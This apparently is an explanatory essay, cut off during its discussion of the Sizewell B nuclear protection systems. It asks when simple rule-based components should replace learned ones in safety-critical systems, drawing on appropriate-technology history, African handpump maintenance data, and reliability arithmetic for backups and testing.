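# Choosing the simplest adequate technology in safety-critical AI: when a non-learned component should replace a learned one

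## What does appropriate technology mean, and what counts as a simple component?

Appropriate technology is the practice of choosing technology to fit the people, skills and resources of the place where it will be used. It began in development economics, as an objection to shipping expensive Western machinery into poor countries, and people associate it with things like hand-powered water pumps, solar lamps and bicycles. The phrase now has two common meanings: the simplest technology that achieves the intended purpose, and engineering that takes proper account of its social and environmental effects.

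Hospitals, railways and chemical plants can often get the same protection from a fixed rule written by an engineer, a small statistical model, or a neural network with billions of parameters. The simplest-adequate principle seems to imply that they should choose the simplest option that works, and some official guidance similarly advises operators to prefer established capabilities. But "simplest" and "adequate" were loosely defined even in their original setting, and they need much more precise definitions before anyone applies them to a reactor or a ventilator.

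### From intermediate to appropriate technology

E. F. Schumacher, the economist behind the idea, worked for Britain's National Coal Board from 1950 to 1970. He spent the 1960s helping to mechanise British mines while arguing abroad for hand tools and village workshops (Leonard, 2022, *Between the ‘Hand-Loom’ and the ‘Samson Stripper’*). He had been reading Gandhi, who had promoted the spinning wheel and village industry in India decades earlier. Schumacher complained that developing countries were trying to jump from the bullock cart to the jet engine with nothing in between.

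In *Small is Beautiful*, Schumacher (1973) defined the "level" of a technology by its equipment cost per workplace. He symbolically called traditional village methods a $1 technology and modern industry a $1,000 technology, and argued that poor districts needed something around $100. He based this on how long a worker would have to save to own a workplace. A worker who saves a month's pay each year needs twelve years if the workplace costs about one year's income, but 120 years if it costs ten years' income. He favored simplicity for a separate reason, which was to keep down the demand for skilled people.

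In 1964 Schumacher presented this "intermediate technology" at a development conference in Cambridge, where Nicholas Kaldor, a former wartime colleague, accused him of promoting the waste of capital. Schumacher and his allies founded the Intermediate Technology Development Group the next year. Akubue, in *Appropriate Technology for Socioeconomic Development in Third World Countries*, traces the change from "intermediate" to "appropriate" to a 1968 conference at Oxford. Critics there and afterwards felt that "intermediate" sounded second-rate and implied a technical fix separate from social and political conditions.

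Since the word "appropriate" was adopted, people have disagreed about what the technology should be appropriate to. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) published a paper that defined appropriate technology as the level of technology best suited to an identified problem. Under that definition, a very complicated technology could be appropriate. The central criterion in *Appropriate technology*, a reference entry from the engineers' professional association IEEE, is that the user community can sustain the technology independently. Many people assume that appropriate technology must be small, cheap and labour-intensive. Akubue thinks Schumacher did more than anyone to create that impression, although Schumacher once told friends that in a world of small organisations he would have written a book called *Big Is Beautiful*.

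In *Technology Choice*, Willoughby (1990) separates definitions of appropriate technology that list fixed traits, such as small or simple, from those that state a general principle. He argues that lists of traits make sense only once somebody has specified the context, and he defines appropriate technology as technology "tailored to fit" a particular place and period. One of his examples concerns biogas digesters, tanks that turn dung into cooking gas. A. K. N. Reddy and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Science found that in villages with feudal patterns of landownership, small digesters widened the gap between landowners and peasants. Larger digesters under cooperative ownership helped the poor more, so choosing a digester because it was small would have been a mistake there.

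Schumacher's four requirements were that workplaces should be where people already live, that they should be cheap, that production methods should be simple enough to need little high skill, and that materials and markets should be local. He aimed for employment, low cost and self-reliance, not safety. Leonard's history includes one example of an advanced machine destroying a crude but effective alarm, though the argument for intermediate technology did not rest on it. Coal-cutting machines spared miners the worst of the labour, but their noise drowned out the cracking sounds that had warned the men of danger.

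Applying the idea to safety is an extension, and Schumacher's acceptance of lower output does not carry over. He thought it more important that everybody should produce something than that a few people should produce a great deal, even if total output might sometimes be smaller as a result. A village may be better off making somewhat less cloth in exchange for more jobs, but it is much harder to justify a smoke detector that misses somewhat more fires.

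### Terms from safety engineering and machine learning

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment. Examples include ventilators and automatic train braking. Harm includes damage to property as well as injury. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe once its risk falls below a tolerable level. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to agree on that level, which differs for the same aircraft in airline and military service. Engineers then set targets for the system's parts, often as safety integrity levels from 1 (least critical) to 4 (most critical). The National Academies suggest level 1 for traffic lights and level 4 for fly-by-wire flight controls.

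"Adequate" can then mean good enough to keep risk below the tolerable level. One problem is that the principle, read literally, requires choosing the simpler of two adequate components even if it allows ten times as many accidents as the other.

A steam boiler with a pressure alarm will serve to illustrate the remaining terms.

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective component fails when it has to act. An alarm that fails to sound in one overpressure out of a thousand has a probability of failure on demand of 0.001. If overpressures happen twice a year, the operators should expect the alarm to miss one about every 500 years.

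Availability is the share of time in which a component is able to do its job. An alarm that is out of service for three and a half days a year has an availability of about 99 percent. Better logic cannot make up for poor availability. If overpressures occur at random times, this alarm will miss about one in a hundred of them because it is out of service.

Verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive checking, that a component meets its specification. If the pressure sensor has only 1,024 possible readings, an engineer can feed all of them to the alarm and confirm that it sounds on exactly the readings the specification requires. The specification may still be wrong. If it sets the alarm to sound at 12 bar and the boiler bursts at 11, a verified alarm will not sound in time.

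A learned component gets its behaviour from fitting to data, such as a thousand hours of past boiler readings in which somebody has marked the dangerous episodes. A rule-based component follows conditions, formulas or thresholds that people wrote. The National Academies list linear regression and decision trees as learned components alongside deep neural networks, and small learned components have few enough parameters (the numbers that fitting adjusts) for a person to inspect them all. The National Academies also warn that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. For camera and radar data, coverage is hard even to define, because every input is far from every other.

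Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the world changes and no longer matches the data or assumptions behind a component. Suppose that corrosion thins the boiler's walls over ten years, until a once harmless pressure becomes dangerous. Both a model fitted to the early years and a threshold that an engineer calculated by hand from the original drawings will then be wrong.

### One alarm, seven ways to build it

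Most of the range of options can do the boiler's job, at least on paper:

- A mechanical interlock, which is a device that physically blocks a dangerous state. Steam pushes a piston against a spring, and at a set pressure the piston shuts the fuel valve and trips a bell.
- A threshold. A sensor measures the pressure, and a circuit sounds the alarm above 10 bar.
- A set of rules. The alarm sounds above 10 bar, or above 8 bar if the pressure is climbing fast, but not in the first minute after start-up unless the water is low, and so on.
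- A computed table. Engineers write a mathematical model of the boiler and put a cost on missed and false alarms, and a computer works out in advance the best response to every combination of pressure, temperature and water level. With 100 steps for each reading the table has a million entries. In service the device only looks up the current one.
- A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the readings into a probability of danger. An analyst fits the weights to past records.
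- A deep network, made of many layers of simple computing units with perhaps millions of parameters. It could work from the raw sound of the boiler as well as from the gauges.
- A language model, a very large network whose basic training is to predict the next word of a text. It could take in the sensor log together with the maintenance notes and the shift handover, and reply in words.

The order runs roughly from simple to complex, but it does not run neatly from hand-written to learned. The computed table is already a puzzle, since neither a person nor a body of data determined its entries directly. Logistic regression is a clearer case. With pressure x as the only input, the model has two parameters, a and b:

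$$P(\text{danger}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bx)}}$$

Whether a component is learned is a separate question from whether it is simple. Suppose that fitting gives a = −20 and b = 2, and that the plant wants the alarm to sound once the probability of danger reaches 10 percent. Solving for x gives about 8.9 bar. The learned model is then a threshold at 8.9 bar, and no test of the finished alarm could distinguish it from one that an engineer had set at the same pressure by judgement. The two differ only in where the number came from, and therefore in what might be wrong with it. The engineer may have misjudged, or the records used for fitting may have come from a different boiler.

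Training adjusts the parameters of the large learned systems at the end of the list to reduce a loss function, a score of the errors made on the training data. The National Academies point out that even a perfect score guarantees nothing about new inputs. Nor can anyone discover which inputs a system will get wrong by inspecting its internals. Designers accept these limits mainly because such systems can work in what the National Academies call open worlds, environments that nobody has fully mapped or modelled, such as a city street. A boiler room is a much less open environment, which is partly why a threshold looks so attractive there.

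Designers can combine items from the list. In runtime assurance, for example, a simple, checked component monitors a complex one and can take over from it. The simpler function that takes over is called the fallback.

### Four things people mean by "simple"

Schumacher expected intermediate equipment to be "fairly simple and therefore understandable", and suitable for repair on the spot. The inference from simple to understandable is reasonable for the hand tools and rice huller in his group's 1967 catalogue. Akubue doubts a related assumption, quoting an earlier writer's remark that scale, complexity and expense do not always go together. The problem is greater with alarms, because people call a component simple for at least four different reasons: it has few parts, a person can understand it, an engineer can verify it, or its users can repair it.

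The number of parts in a component depends on what is counted as belonging to it. A program that sends boiler readings to a language model over the internet may be ten lines long, while a threshold that runs on a modern chip depends on a vast number of transistors. Having few parts also does not guarantee that a component can be verified. The interlock is little more than a piston and a spring, but no proof can establish that the spring has not corroded since last month, so the plant has to keep testing it.

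A component can also be verifiable without being understandable. Suppose a set of rules has grown over the years to cover 30 yes-or-no conditions, with exceptions to the exceptions. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they have to cover about a billion combinations, which nobody can hold in mind. The learned two-parameter model is simpler in this respect, because anyone with a pocket calculator can find its alarm point. Yet a computer checking a million combinations a second could verify the whole rule set in about 18 minutes. The million-entry table can likewise be checked in full, though nobody could hold all of it in mind.

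Repair can conflict with verification. If operators can turn the alarm point up with a screwdriver, they can correct it when the boiler ages, and they can also invalidate the engineer's checks. A supplier who seals the controller protects those checks but leaves the plant unable to fix it. Willoughby distinguishes the end inherent in a device from the end its users have in mind. An alarm that always sounds at 10 bar does what its makers built it to do, but if it rings forty times a night and the operators stuff a rag in the bell, it no longer serves the purpose they wanted it for.

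Ease of use is different from ease of repair. A phone is easy to use, but hardly any owner could repair one. Thousands of technicians in African towns, most of them with little formal education, nevertheless make a living repairing the common models. Whether users can keep a device working therefore depends as much on the tools, parts and skills available nearby as on the design. Village handpumps provide a long field record on this point.

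## What happened when people chose simple, locally maintained technology?

Up to 200 million people in sub-Saharan Africa get their daily water from handpumps. Since the early 1980s, aid agencies have tried to supply pumps that villagers can repair themselves. Few other simple devices have such a long record of successes and failures. The pumps became easier to repair, but about a quarter are not working at any given time.

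### A pump that villagers could repair

A handpump is a lever attached to a string of rods. The rods run down a pipe called the rising main to a piston in a cylinder below the water level, and each stroke lifts water up the pipe. Most of the difficult repairs are underground, sometimes 45 metres down.

The older colonial pumps ran for years under constant abuse. When they broke, few villages could mend them, and most governments could not provide a reliable repair service. *VLOM for Rural Water Supply* (Colin, 1999), a literature review for British aid staff, describes how India tried to solve this with the India Mark II pump of 1979. Villagers did the routine upkeep, local mechanics did harder repairs, and government mobile teams, each responsible for 500 pumps, did the complex underground work. Downtime fell substantially at first. Then the number of pumps outgrew the mobile teams' capacity,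 and average downtime rose to 45 days.

The United Nations Development Programme and the World Bank therefore set out to develop a pump for Africa that needed no such teams. They called the idea village-level operation and maintenance, or VLOM. Arlosoroff, Tschannerl and colleagues (1987), in *Community Water Supply*, presented the conclusions of five years of this work. A VLOM pump had to meet four conditions:

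- a village caretaker with minimal skills and a few tools could maintain it easily;
- factories in the country could make it, mainly so that spare parts would be available;
- it was robust and reliable in the field;
- it was cost-effective.

The classic example is the Afridev, which went into production in Kenya in 1985.

The reasoning behind VLOM is easiest to see as arithmetic:

$$\text{days lost per year} = \text{breakdowns per year} \times \text{days per repair}$$

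A pump that breaks four times a year and is fixed three days later each time loses 12 days a year. A sturdier pump that breaks once every two years but then waits 90 days for a government truck loses an average of 45 days a year. An easily repaired pump can therefore be the better choice even if it breaks more often, provided that somebody repairs it.

Project staff soon applied the idea to the village as well as the pump. They formed water committees, trained caretakers and arranged for shops to sell spares. Loughborough University's *VLOM pumps*, a short technical guide, explains that villagers were supposed to manage the maintenance but could call in someone from outside for complicated repairs.

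By the early 1990s, pumps had fallen into disrepair throughout the developing world. Faulty hardware was one cause. In Ethiopia, the Afridev's seals absorbed water and swelled until they were difficult to remove, and its clip-on rod joints came off after a few months. Communities rarely did preventive maintenance. Many projects had planned their schedules around drilling and given caretakers only a little training during installation. Colin distinguishes places where VLOM failed from places where nobody had really tried it.

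Where people did try it, the results could be very good. A project in Karonga, Malawi, installed Afridevs for 60,000 people and spent four years preparing the villages to maintain them. Two years after all support ended, 95 percent of the pumps were working, and villagers had even replaced rods and sections of pipe. In Inhambane, Mozambique, 97 percent of 135 Afridevs were working after three years of training by the charity CARE, and average downtime was under ten days. But VLOM was meant for places where government services were inadequate, and Colin found little evidence of any government supporting it effectively on its own.

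### One pump in four

*Functionality of handpump water supplies* (Foster, Furey and colleagues, 2019) drew on inventories and reports from 47 countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. It estimated that sub-Saharan Africa had 680,000 handpumps in 2015 and that 175,000 of them, or 26 percent, were not working. The broken pumps represented roughly $1.5–2.5 billion of investment. The difference from an older, widely quoted figure of 36 percent is not good evidence of improvement, because the older figure rested on expert estimates that nobody could check.

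The true share of pumps out of action is probably higher than 26 percent. One of the main databases behind the estimate counts a pump as working if any water comes out on the day of the visit, and inventories tend to miss pumps that people have abandoned and forgotten. The Rural Water Supply Network's *Functionality of water supply handpumps in Cameroon (Central Africa)* reports that one in three of about 20,600 pumps were out of action, based on council plans from 2010 to 2022.

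In the terms used for the boiler alarm, handpumps have an availability of about 74 percent, which would be hopeless for an alarm. Even that depends on a generous definition of "working". Mkandawire, Mwathunga and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of hand pump boreholes functionality in Malawi*, tested a random sample of 200 boreholes in five districts:

| Test | Share passing |
|---|---|
| Gives water on the day | 74% |
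| Also gives at least 10 litres a minute | 66% |
| Also out of action for less than a month in the past year | 55% |
| Also meets international drinking-water guidelines | 43% |

The same team scored how well each village managed its pump and rated 86 percent of the arrangements as functional or highly functional. They saw no simple relationship between good management and a good pump, which weakens the case that village organisation was what had been missing.

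User fees seem to matter more as pumps age. In *Barriers to handpump serviceability in Malawi*, Truslove, Coulson and colleagues (2020) analysed records of 21,997 Afridev handpumps. Among pumps whose users paid a monthly fee, 88 percent were fully functional at one year old and 68 percent at fifteen. Where users paid nothing, the share fell from 83 percent to 43 percent. Villages that collect fees may also be richer or differ in other ways, so the fees may not explain the whole gap. But fees can help in an obvious way, by paying for replacement parts. Rods and rising mains last only three to five years, so a pump designed to last fifteen needs several sets.

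### Why pumps break and why they stay broken

Counting broken pumps does not explain why they broke. In *Connecting narratives and numbers*, MacAllister, Whaley and colleagues (2026) examined 145 handpumped boreholes in detail: 45 in Ethiopia, 50 in Malawi and 50 in Uganda. They chose these from an earlier random survey of 600 to cover the full range from good performance to abandonment, so the sample is not representative and cannot be used to estimate national failure rates.

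At each site, the researchers dismantled the pump, tested how fast water flowed into the borehole, and lowered a camera into it. A second team spent two days talking to villagers. The researchers then scored every site on four physical and technical factors (groundwater, borehole, pump, and pipes and rods) and seven social ones (demand, finances, leadership, motivation, skills, spare parts and outside support). Among sites with usable answers, a third had no breakdown in the previous year, and about half were out of action for more than four weeks in total.

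The researchers fitted logistic regressions to see which factors were associated with which outcomes. These are the same type of model as the two-parameter boiler alarm, but with more inputs. Some sites lacked data for some outcomes, so the sample differs by outcome.

| Outcome | Pumps | Main factors |
|---|---|---|
| Any breakdown in the past year | 100 | Groundwater, borehole construction, pump condition; also demand |
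| More than one breakdown | 100 | Finances, motivation, leadership, outside support, pump condition, groundwater |
| More than four weeks' downtime in the past year | 70 | Demand, finances, spare parts |
| Latest outage longer than a week | 92 | Skills, leadership, demand, groundwater, position of the cylinder |
| Repair done within the year | 69 | Skills in the community |

Physical and technical conditions mostly determined whether a pump failed. How long a village went without water over the year depended mainly on how many people used the pump, whether they could raise money, and whether they could get parts. These two outcomes correspond roughly to the two terms in the arithmetic above. A simpler pump may shorten each repair, but it doesn't correct a badly placed borehole.

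*Contribution of physical factors to handpump borehole functionality in Africa* (MacAllister, Nedaw and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same 145 sites, reported that at 19 percent of them the borehole was in rock that could not deliver water fast enough to sustain a handpump. More than half of the galvanised iron pipes had corroded. The Afridev uses plastic pipes, which do not rust, but 82 percent of the plastic pipes had some damage.

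Surprisingly, in the 2026 paper, ineffective outside support was associated with more repeated breakdowns than no support at all. Ineffective financial arrangements showed the same pattern. Both results concern the number of breakdowns, not downtime, and the association for support was weak. Villagers who expect no help may fix small faults quickly themselves. They may also report fewer problems, which would make their pumps look more reliable than they are.

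One Ethiopian site shows how poor support can do harm. A foreign charity had maintained the site's pump and had the equipment for pulling up its iron pipes. When the charity left abruptly, the district water office took over. Its staff had to remove the pipes by hand and became reluctant to attempt some repairs. The pump broke down more than three times in the year before the researchers came and was out of action for over a month. Villagers suspected the office of not repairing it in good faith.

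Regression can show which factors tend to occur with failure, but it cannot establish causation. Better leadership, for instance, was associated with more breakdowns, possibly because leaders emerge in villages where the pump keeps failing. The samples are also small. The factors in the model of annual downtime were selected from eleven candidates using data on 70 pumps, about half of which had long downtime. That leaves only about three such pumps per candidate factor, and statisticians often ask for ten or more. MacAllister and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and do not generalise beyond their sites. The broad difference between breaking and staying broken fits what engineers would expect and deserves some confidence, but the finding about bad support is much less certain.

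The site visits also give reason to doubt that local control is good in itself. At one pump in Uganda, which served about 400 households, the caretaker collected fees up to a year in advance and turned away anyone who had not paid. Because she already had the money, she had little reason to hurry a repair, and a breakdown gave her a chance to demand more. At a well-run site in Ethiopia, village officials had the pump locked to make people attend meetings.

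### Servicing pumps before they break

Charities that maintain pumps often assume they cannot afford preventive servicing. *Keep the Water Flowing* (Zhai, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with about 47,000 records of whether pumps were working, which three charities collected from 3,584 pumps over a decade. In Malawi the charity telephoned villages to check on their pumps. In Ethiopia villagers were supposed to ring a call centre, but many broken pumps went unreported because people had no phone. In the Central African Republic mechanics visited on a fixed schedule, whether or not the pump was broken.

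The researchers used a Markov decision process, a model in which each decision changes the odds of what happens next. It estimates from past breakdowns when pumps are likely to fail. It then compares options for where to send the mechanics now by their effect on later failures, within the charity's resources. In *Handpumps Bring Water to Rural African Communities, but Many Are Broken*, a summary for general readers on allAfrica, the researchers write that scheduled maintenance could cut downtime by as much as 60 percent in some settings. They say it would cost no more than leaving pumps unserviced, because it prevents expensive major repairs.

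The 60 percent figure was calculated from past records and is not yet a field result, since the charities have only said that they plan to use the model. Some of the advice is still useful. Waiting for a call can work well where breakdowns are rare and reporting is reliable, but a fixed schedule does better where breakdowns are frequent, even with poor information. The researchers also doubt that charities short of money should spend more on monitoring, and would fund spare parts and repair teams first. Fairly sophisticated software may still turn out to be the best way to keep a simple pump running.

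### Hospital machines and mobile phones

*When Boreholes Fail* (Iwunze and Mujuru, 2026) describes a primary health centre in Benue State, Nigeria, that has to buy water from vendors whenever its manual borehole breaks down, while pregnant women and newborns still need care.

More sophisticated hospital equipment has a poor record too. Perry and Malkin (2011), in *Effectiveness of Medical Equipment Donations to Improve Health Systems*, compiled inventories of about 112,000 pieces of medical equipment in poorer countries, including equipment that was not donated, and found 38 percent out of service. The main causes were a lack of training, poor management and weak infrastructure. To keep a donated machine in use, a hospital also needs trained users, a service budget and a steady power supply.

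Most of the out-of-service hospital machines were simple enough to repair locally. *Evidence-Based Approach to the Maintenance of Laboratory and Medical Equipment in Resource-Poor Settings* (Malkin and Keane, 2010) describes how engineers and engineering students attempted repairs on some 2,500 out-of-service items at 60 hospitals in 11 countries. They got 72 percent working again without importing any parts. About a quarter of those repairs involved only installing the machine properly or teaching someone to use it.

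Mobile phones are far more complicated than handpumps or most donated machines, and no village can make one, yet hundreds of millions of people in sub-Saharan Africa use them. Network companies maintain the masts because they lose revenue when a mast is down. Customers pay in small prepaid amounts. If a handset breaks, its owner has a strong reason to take it to a technician in town, whereas a communal pump may stay broken for months while 200 households argue about who should pay. Phones also offered something that people badly wanted and could own privately, so good maintenance alone does not explain their success.

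### The case against the movement

Paul Polak (2010) wrote in *The Death of Appropriate Technology I* that the appropriate technology movement had "died peacefully in its sleep" about a decade earlier. He blamed well-meaning tinkerers who did not design for a market, such as an engineer he had met who was designing a combined plough, cultivator and cart for African farmers and had no idea what it would cost. As far as Polak knew, only a handful of the movement's tools had reached more than 10,000 of the people who needed them. His own organisation, International Development Enterprises, sells cheap irrigation equipment to poor farmers. Its foot-operated treadle pump sold for $25 including the well, and farmers had bought more than 2.5 million.

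The treadle pump is itself simple, cheap and locally usable, so Polak objected to how the movement designed and distributed things, not to simplicity. Markets may also not reach the poorest people. Nelson (2012), in *Design for the Other 90% and Appropriate Technology*, compared IDE with Practical Action, the organisation that grew out of Schumacher's group. A farmer IDE featured in Zambia already had land, farming knowledge and access to markets. Practical Action's treadle-pump project in Nepal sought out landless and socially excluded households and gave them training and land to farm. Nelson concludes that Practical Action seems to work with poorer families. Her evidence comes largely from the organisations' own videos and documents, so it is better evidence of their aims than of their results.

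Critics have also long charged that appropriate technology means second-rate technology for the poor, and some of the intended users have agreed. Colin reports that some communities in Guinea-Bissau would have paid for a tap in the yard but did not think a handpump was enough of an improvement to pay for. Truslove and colleagues add that community management let donors and charities escape responsibility for upkeep while still claiming to empower people.

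Defenders can reply that the better alternative often does not exist or does not work. MacAllister and colleagues cite earlier studies in which handpumps were often more likely to be working than piped supplies. Despite the disappointments, Colin had little doubt that VLOM pumps were more useful than the ones they replaced.

A more philosophical reply uses Willoughby's definition of appropriate technology as whatever fits the place and period. By that definition, the failed pumps and tool carriers were not appropriate. But then no failure could count against the principle, so it is more useful to derive predictions from it that could turn out to be wrong.

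### Five predictions

The following predictions could apply to any technology, and the record supports some of them better than others.

1. **A simple device with no maintainer still stays broken.** This has the strongest support. Around 175,000 handpumps were idle in 2015, and skills in the community were the main factor in whether a needed repair happened within the year. The good results in Karonga and Inhambane came after years of training people to do repairs.

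2. **Dependence on distant suppliers lengthens outages.** Support is moderate. Problems with spare parts went with longer annual downtime in the three-country study, though most sites there had no such problem. Karonga's village shops stopped selling spares because there was too little business, and people managed with wholesalers in town. The hospital repairs also show that people can blame missing imports for faults they could fix locally. For solar and other off-grid power, *Strengthening Energy Access in Remote Off-Grid Contexts* (2025) recommends a basic stock of spares on hand and a supply chain chosen in advance for harder repairs. That seems about right, since distance does the most harm when nobody has planned for it.

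3. **Complex devices succeed when someone else reliably maintains the complexity.** Mobile phones fit this well, and there is a closer comparison among pumps. A project in one region of Guinea-Bissau got 90 percent of handpumps working even though three quarters were not VLOM designs, using trained local mechanics with outside backing. The mechanics earned so little that after four years they could not replace their bicycles. India's overloaded mobile teams and the charity that left Ethiopia show what happens when the maintainer is not reliable. *Determinants of rural hand-pump functionality through maintenance provision* (2022), which analyses a large travelling-mechanic programme in the Central African Republic, cautions that the conditions for lasting success are still poorly understood.

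4. **Users abandon devices that do the job worse.** The evidence is a few vivid cases. In Guinea-Bissau a supposedly village-maintainable pump, the WAVIN, broke so often that people in one area stopped repairing it even when the parts were free. At a site in Ethiopia, villagers remembered their old India Mark II as needing fewer repairs than the Afridev that replaced it. The Afridev had worked for only four months in three years, and many households used private wells instead. People with no other source tend to put up with a bad pump, as the 400 households in Uganda did, so continued use does not prove that a device is adequate.

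5. **What is appropriate changes with place and time.** There are plenty of examples. The India Mark II became the world's most widely used handpump, but its iron pipes corrode in Uganda's groundwater, and its maintenance system often failed in Africa or never got started. In the 1990s a well cost about $1,000 to drill in India and over $10,000 in many African countries. Afridevs in Mozambique broke down much more often when installed deeper than 45 metres. As a prediction, though, this one is almost too easy to confirm. It becomes useful only when someone states beforehand which conditions would change the choice, such as the depth of the water, its acidity or the distance to the nearest mechanic.

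## Why is a simple component easier to prove safe?

Safety engineers like simplicity because a component's makers have to persuade a regulator that it will work before it can control a reactor or a train's brakes, and complexity makes that harder. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, a survey from 2000, Littlewood and Strigini applied the simplest-adequate principle to software, saying that a system should be no more complex than its function requires. One of their main worries was that many systems then in use had no single person who could claim to understand them.

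A simple component might contain fewer faults, or it might only be easier to check. The evidence for these two claims is quite different.

### Sharing out a fixed budget

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published a well-known argument for the first claim in 2001. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, starts from three assumptions. Complexity breeds bugs. The obvious bugs are quick to fix, but the last few are very hard to find. And every project has a finite budget. A formula that fits the first two is

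$$R = e^{-kCt/E}$$

where R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort that goes into building and checking it, and k is a constant that sets the scale. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it. If kt = 0.1 and C = 1, one unit of effort gives a reliability of 0.905, two units give 0.951 and four give 0.975. Each doubling gains about half as much as the one before.

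Sha used the formula to judge a popular way of making software reliable, which is to have separate teams write several versions and let them vote. Its supporters compare it to planting a mixture of crops so that one disease cannot kill them all. But if three teams share one unit of effort, each version has a reliability of only r = e^(−0.3), or 0.741. A majority vote works when at least two versions do, so the reliability of the whole is

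$$3r^2 - 2r^3 \approx 0.833$$

That is worse than putting all the effort into one version.

Sha's alternative was to keep one complex version and add a much simpler backup that does only what safety requires. Power steering is an example. The motor makes the wheel easy to turn, but the driver must still be able to steer if the power fails, and a mechanical linkage is enough for that. Suppose the backup has a tenth of the complexity and the two share the effort equally. The complex version then has a reliability of e^(−0.2), or 0.819, and the backup has e^(−0.02), or 0.980. If the system fails only when both do, its reliability is

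$$1 - (1 - 0.819)(1 - 0.980) \approx 0.996$$

The same formula gives figures for some other ways of spending the budget, and they are worth seeing side by side.

| Design, with one unit of effort in total | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One complex version | 0.905 |
| Three complex versions with a majority vote | 0.833 |
| Two complex versions, either of which is enough | 0.967 |
| A complex version and a simple backup | 0.996 |
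| The simple version alone | 0.990 |

The vote does badly mainly because the teams split the budget. It would reach 0.975 if each team had a full unit of effort. Some of the backup's advantage also comes from the arrangement rather than from simplicity, since two complex versions do quite well when either one is enough. The last row matters most for deciding whether to replace a complex component, because there the simple version gets most of the safety benefit without a complex partner.

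The figure of 0.996 assumes that failures are independent, and nothing in the formula supports that assumption. In the worst case, the backup fails only in situations where the complex version has already failed. Reliability then falls to 0.980, with more than five times as many failures as at 0.996 but still far fewer than with one complex version.

Imperfect switching reduces reliability more. If the switch detects 90 percent of the complex version's failures, reliability falls to 0.979 even if the two versions fail independently. If it detects only about half, the pair is no better than one complex version. The pair is safer than the simple version alone only if the switch detects more than 96 percent of the complex version's failures.

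The slides give an example of a task where failure is easy to detect. Joe has to write a program that sorts a list. He gets an A if it is correct and fast, a B if it is correct but slow, and an F if it is wrong. He remembers a slow method well but has only a 50 percent chance of getting the fast one right. Joe should use the fast method, check the result, and fall back on the slow one if the check fails. Checking that a list is in order takes a single pass. He also has to check that every item is still there, because a faulty program that dropped half the list could pass the first test. Sha's version of this arrangement for control systems is called Simplex.

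The most doubtful assumption is that a backup with a tenth of the complexity exists. One does for steering, but if the safety task is to spot a child in the road, the backup must do that too, and C may hardly fall. The formula also requires a value for C, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no generally accepted measure of complexity. Sha's argument is therefore best read as a warning about budgets, with reliabilities that illustrate the argument but do not predict what any real project will achieve.

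### How much testing can show

Engineers can't look up k for a real component, so they have to estimate its reliability another way, most obviously by testing it.

Suppose a component's probability of failure on demand is p. The chance that it survives n demands without failing is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 99 percent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, the testers need enough demands that a component exactly at that limit would have had only a 1 percent chance of passing them all:

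$$(1 - 0.0001)^n = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 46{,}050$$

The required number of tests is n ≈ 4.6/p, so a target ten times stricter takes ten times as many tests. The boiler from earlier has two overpressures a year, so 46,000 of them would take about 23,000 years of service. Simulating them at ten minutes each would take about 320 days of continuous testing, which is feasible. A single failure raises the total to about 66,000 tests. If the engineers then repair the fault, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, should start again from zero.

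Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, put the practical limit of such testing at about 1 in 10,000, provided that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real operation and testers have a sound way of telling whether each response was right. Testers can meet both conditions in a boiler room, but on a city street nobody knows how often each kind of scene occurs, and people have to label the scenes by hand.

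Software can also handle one input correctly and fail on a similar one, whereas a bridge that holds a ten-tonne lorry will hold a five-tonne one. Littlewood and Strigini therefore warn against assuming that a program will work in one setting because it ran without failure in a similar one.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 is enough for many protective systems, which act only occasionally, but far from enough for equipment that must work continuously. The usual target for the worst failures in aircraft control is one in a billion per hour, and Littlewood and Rushby explain where such a figure can come from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, and none of these hundred failures should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each failure can have a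 rate of only about one in a billion hours. Showing that by testing with 99 percent confidence would take 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini had examined this problem in 1993, in an article on ultra-high reliability. With no other evidence to go on, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a probability of about

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

of running for another s hours. A thousand good hours therefore buy an even chance of a thousand more. The article went on to consider trends in bug-fixing, good engineering practice and combinations of several kinds of evidence. Each helps a little, but none of them gets anywhere near one in a billion for complex software.

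This limit applies to what engineers can show in advance, and the software may be more reliable than they can show. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites an analysis of US aviation records that tentatively put failure rates for some avionics software between one per million hours and one per hundred million hours. Such figures are available only after years of flying, so they can't help anyone decide whether the first aircraft should fly.

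When engineers test by sampling, a threshold and a deep network both need 46,050 failure-free demands to support the same claim. But engineers need not rely on sampling for the threshold, because they can check all 1,024 possible readings from its sensor. They cannot do the same for a network that takes images, since even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10 to the power of 24,000 possible values.

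### A channel that might be perfect

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its own backup components. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. In the early 1990s, assessors had to decide how much confidence to place in the two systems together. Nobody thought they could plausibly claim that the primary software had no faults. Its original target was a 1 in 10,000 probability of failure on demand, but the regulator accepted 1 in 1,000 after a study showed that the risk would still be tolerable.

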